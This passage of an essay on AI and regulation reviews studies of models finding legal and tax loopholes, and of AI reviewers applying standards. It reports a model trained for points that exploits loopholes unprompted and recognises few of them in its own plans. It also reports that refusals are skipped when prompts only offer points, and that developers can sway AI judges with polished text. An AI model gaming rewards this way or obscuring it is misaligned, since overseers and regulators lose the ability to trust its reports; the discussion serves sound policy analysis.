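In each round, the model writes six plans. A plan that breaks the rules added so far earns nothing. A plan that complies earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score to date, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the round's plans, so the maximum is 2. After the round, the system writes a patch for each successful loophole and adds it to the text the model reads in the next round. Ten rounds produce 60 plans per setting.

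Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited 61.25% of the loopholes that the historical amendments had closed. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched at least one amendment. After the same training, four other freely downloadable models exploited between 46% and 52% of the closed loopholes.

The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused when asked outright for a loophole, but almost never when the prompt only offered points. The trained model recognised 37% of the loopholes in its own plans when asked to check them. These results make it more plausible that training could teach an agent to split payments, and asking the agent might not reveal that it does this.

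### How much the training added

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three methods that used the same number of plans but no training.

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, without patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Ten rounds with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Repeatedly combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
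| Training with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The first row matters most. Asking the untrained model for 60 plans recovered 53.75% of the historical loopholes, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional settings, the trained model did worse than plain sampling. A model trained on the historical settings did much better on the fictional ones, but the researchers reported the best of several saved versions, which inflates the result. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary models can already find loopholes than that training makes them much better at it. This is still a problem for regulators, because anyone can ask a free model for 60 plans.

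Some of this could be memory, since journalists and lawyers have written about the historical loopholes and the model may have read their work. In a setting about drug patents, its discoveries followed the order in which Congress and the courts had closed the gaps, then continued to reforms that Congress has so far only proposed. This could reflect either foresight or memory of the published debate. The fictional settings are a better test because nobody has written about loopholes in those worlds. Plain sampling still found 60.60% there, so memory cannot explain everything. But each fictional setting was built around a planted loophole of a familiar type, which may be easier to spot than a gap in a real statute.

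A plan also counted as successful if a simulator gave it points. Liu and colleagues checked their method fairly carefully. People accepted 89.8% of the simulator's readings of plans, and the AI judge that matched plans to amendments agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. The untrained model could barely beat chance when asked which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so the training probably did not just teach it which plans the simulator favours. But no court or regulator had a chance to reject a plan as abusive.

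For that reason the study cannot settle the choice between rules and standards, which it did not compare. Researchers could run the same settings with an anti-avoidance clause in the original text and a separate reviewer to apply it. If the model then found far fewer profitable plans, that would be the first direct evidence that open wording holds up better against AI.

### A hundred rounds of patching

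Liu and colleagues extended five historical settings to 100 rounds to test whether patching would eventually stop the model from finding loopholes. The model found 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each setting, and the system added 12 to 58 patches. Many patches blocked the visible way of scoring points but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans often kept the same trick and changed the wording to suit the latest patch. The researchers conclude that loopholes and patches keep prompting more of each other.

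Their figures are more favourable to patching than that suggests. In all five settings the highest score came no later than about halfway through, and in four no plan passed in the final round. Patching reduced what the model gained from loopholes, though it didn't stop the model from finding more.

A platform might be satisfied with that, since 58 patches at the earlier illustrative price of 5,000 each would cost 290,000, which a large operator could afford. A legislature could not pass 58 amendments to one law quickly enough to be useful.

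### Looking for tax schemes before anyone uses them

The same search could help the people who draft the rules. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would test a draft tax law, regulation or court opinion against all existing tax law and flag combinations that cut tax. Human tax lawyers would then decide which combinations were plausible, and the drafters could close those gaps before publication. With such a check, Congress might have noticed in 1997 the combination of retirement accounts and export companies that the Benenson family later used in *Summa Holdings*.

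Checking a new legal text for loopholes is much quicker than searching the whole body of law. Suppose there are 100,000 existing texts and each scheme combines two. A new text creates 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing texts form almost five billion pairs among themselves. A tax adviser can run the same quick check on the day the law comes out, so the drafter's advantage is being able to run it first.

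Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that big accounting firms would build such a tool before the government did. They wanted to require taxpayers to report any scheme found with AI, unless the general public could use the same AI. That exception made sense in 2022, when they thought a working tool was years away. It would now miss much of the problem, since Liu and colleagues used a model that anyone can download.

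*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested how well models could check tax schemes, fill in a missing step, and invent a scheme from the law and the taxpayer's goals alone. For the test, a tax expert spent at least nine hours on each of 36 past schemes, writing out the relevant law, the steps and the reasons the scheme arguably worked.

| Task | Result |
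|---|---|
| Call a sabotaged scheme "viable", where an expert would never do so | o3: 12 of 36; Gemini 2.5: 14; Claude 4: 20 |
| Supply a missing step exactly | Slightly over half at best |
| Invent a scheme that works | o1-preview: 11 of 36; Claude 3.5: 7 |
| Grade invented schemes as the expert did | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.48 |

One of o1-preview's schemes seemed entirely new. According to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the three researchers later described it as "probably a loser in court" and thought that taxpayers would probably have to report it. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores are a low estimate of what current models can do.

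The weakness at checking may be more informative than the scores. A model that is too ready to approve a scheme wastes a tax authority's time with false alarms. It also misleads the adviser, but an adviser needs only one scheme that works and can pay a lawyer to pick it out, while the authority has to look for all of them.

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) relied less on a language model's judgement. They translated a small set of corporate and tax laws into code and had a search program build thousands of company structures. The structures they compared all did business in the same four countries and earned the same revenue, so they should have kept similar profits after tax. Some kept far more, which suggested a loophole. A second program then looked for what the most profitable structures had in common.

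The method recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", an arrangement that multinationals used to avoid billions in tax. The rule it learned had an accuracy of 0.981, which is high partly because most structures were not avoidance. Its precision was 0.833, meaning that about 83% of the structures it flagged were avoidance. Together with its F1 score of 0.743, this implies that it caught about two-thirds of the avoidance structures. The researchers chose the laws with this scheme in mind, so the test doesn't show that the method would find an unknown one.

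The idea behind the method would suit the agent platform well, because two ways of buying the same lamps from the same shop should produce the same number of prompts. A program could generate thousands of ways to spend $180 and list those that produce no prompts. The two payments of $90 would immediately show up on that list.

### Machine-made directions

AI could also make the open standard cheaper to use. In the illustration based on Kaplow's cost model, which assumes 100,000 applications, the standard would become cheaper than the rule if AI cut the cost of each application from 10 to below 1.90. Developers and reviewers both bear that cost, so the saving has to reach both.

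The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett described one way to do this in their 2017 article *The Death of Rules and Standards*. A legislature would state only its goal, and a machine would turn that goal into a specific instruction, or "microdirective", for each person at the moment they act. For example, a driver would see the safe speed for the current road and weather, rather than having to follow a fixed limit or a duty to drive reasonably.

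An agent on the platform would send the details of a purchase to the operator's system before paying. The system might return "ask the user" for a $180 pair of lamps from an unfamiliar shop and "go ahead" for the regular $140 electricity bill. The developer would no longer have to guess, and the platform would not need a threshold that is wrong for half its users.

But the system can only assess the information the agent gives it. A developer could describe the lamps as two unrelated purchases, or submit small variations of the same request until the system approved one. Tax authorities that refuse to give advance rulings fear similar tactics from designers of tax schemes. The operator could limit repeated requests and compare them with what the agent finally bought. The operator would also have to set the system's goal, and a badly chosen goal would lead to the same mistake in every direction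 the system gave.

### Would AI reviewers apply a standard consistently?

A simpler plan is to keep the open wording and have an AI model review every submission and purchase against the rule's purpose. At ten minutes each, human reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to review 50,000 agents once. Wider review would also make smaller penalties effective. If an AI reviewer caught half of all split payments instead of one in a hundred, the penalty needed to cancel out a $9 commission would fall from about $900 to $18.

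False alarms would be manageable if people checked each flag. In the earlier example, developers split 300 of 10,000 purchases over $100. A reviewer that catches half of the splits and wrongly flags 1% of the other purchases would produce 150 correct flags and 97 mistaken ones. Suspending developers automatically would be unfair to many of them, but the platform's staff could easily read all 247 cases.

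It is less clear whether a model can apply a standard this well. No published study seems to have tested how well AI reviews platform submissions against a policy's purpose, so the best evidence comes from experiments on legal judgement.

Models are consistent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent closely. It ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, which had swayed the judges a little, Posner said in a lecture described in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School). In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, AI models made no mistakes while human judges made several.

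Posner doubts that people want this from a judge, because law students are rigid in the same way. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. A reviewer applying an anti-avoidance clause needs that kind of balance, to respect the rule for ordinary developers and set it aside for the few who abuse it.

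Newer models are better, though they seem to lean the same way. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 real criminal cases. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a rigid one that ignored the circumstances, and a loose one with no proper legal basis. GPT-5.6 was closer to the court's judgment than to either alternative in 94% of cases. Across the four commercial models, 39 of the 53 misses were closer to the rigid judgment than to the loose one. Each model had few misses, though, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 12 split almost evenly between the two.

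A consistent answer to a vague question may also come from a remembered rule. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about quantities such as a reasonable delay. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but usually varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models said 24 hours, which is also the legal minimum in several American states. If an AI reviewer likewise decides that users want to be asked about amounts above $100, the platform again has a bright-line rule, but an unpublished one.

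Patel and colleagues also found that models tended to favour governments and companies. The median person thought a car manufacturer should reasonably spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. The models may know more about car makers' budgets than the public does, and the questions gave almost no context. But a regulator that used a model to decide how much safety testing is "reasonable" would need to check for this tendency, especially if the company under review had built the model.

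Calibration is a related problem. The eight models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) identified which facts make conduct seem more or less reasonable to ordinary people, but they were poor at putting a number on how reasonable it seems. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) also concludes that models have some understanding of what breaks a rule and do not just repeat remembered answers. A platform could therefore let the model rank purchases from least to most suspicious and have people decide where on that list to start acting.

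Developers will try to influence the reviewer too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an AI examiner marking answers to a Polish legal qualification exam overrated length and style, and sometimes ranked fatally flawed answers as nearly good enough to pass. A developer could exploit this by writing a long, polished explanation of why splitting payments helps users. Because the reviewer is consistent, an explanation that works once will probably work for every developer who copies it. The platform can protect itself by judging mainly from the payment log, which developers can't embellish, and by sending a random sample of approvals to human reviewers.

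### Who has the advantage?

Regulators have some advantages that AI strengthens. They can test a draft in private for months before anyone else sees it. They decide who hears disputes and what a company must prove, and they can require a licence for an activity instead of listing what is forbidden. A government may also be able to get early access to the best models.

People looking for loopholes can usually adopt new tools faster than regulators, and they need to find only one gap. They can also read the regulator's text while keeping their own conduct private. Some laws have worked mainly because avoiding them cost too much, and cheap AI lets people look for loopholes who could never afford to before. Nobody pays a lawyer $5,000 to save $2,000 in tax, but many people would spend $20 on a chatbot to do it.

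These points suggest that regulators will keep up only if they change how they work. The claim is plausible but too easy to defend, because whenever a regulator falls behind, somebody can say it failed to adapt. It is useful only when applied to particular changes.

Testing drafts with AI is cheap and worth doing, but it won't be enough. If a regulation has ten loopholes and testing finds 61% of them, about four remain. Faster drafting would help even less when drafting isn't what causes the delay. For example, officials could have restricted the H20 chip by letter long before they decided to.

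An anti-avoidance clause helps more than patches do, because even a slow regulator can use it against a scheme that nobody foresaw. If AI multiplied both the patches and the disputes in the earlier illustration by ten, the rule would cost 1,700,000 with patches and 710,000 with a clause. The clause would keep this advantage only if somebody could decide 500 disputes reasonably quickly. AI can sort the cases and draft opinions, but it can just as easily help developers contest every case. Publishing decisions that cover a whole type of scheme would reduce the number of disputes.

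Early access to the best models is regulators' least dependable advantage over frontier developers. A tax authority might have a better model than most taxpayers, but a company that builds frontier models has each new one before any regulator does. Officials who get access 30 days before release still get it later than the company's lawyers. Against these companies, regulators would do better to rely on inspection and the power to demand evidence, which don't require having the stronger model.

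The agent platform needs to adapt least, because it can already change its policy quickly and could have an AI model read every payment. But better AI will not help if the operator leaves a gap open to protect its commission.
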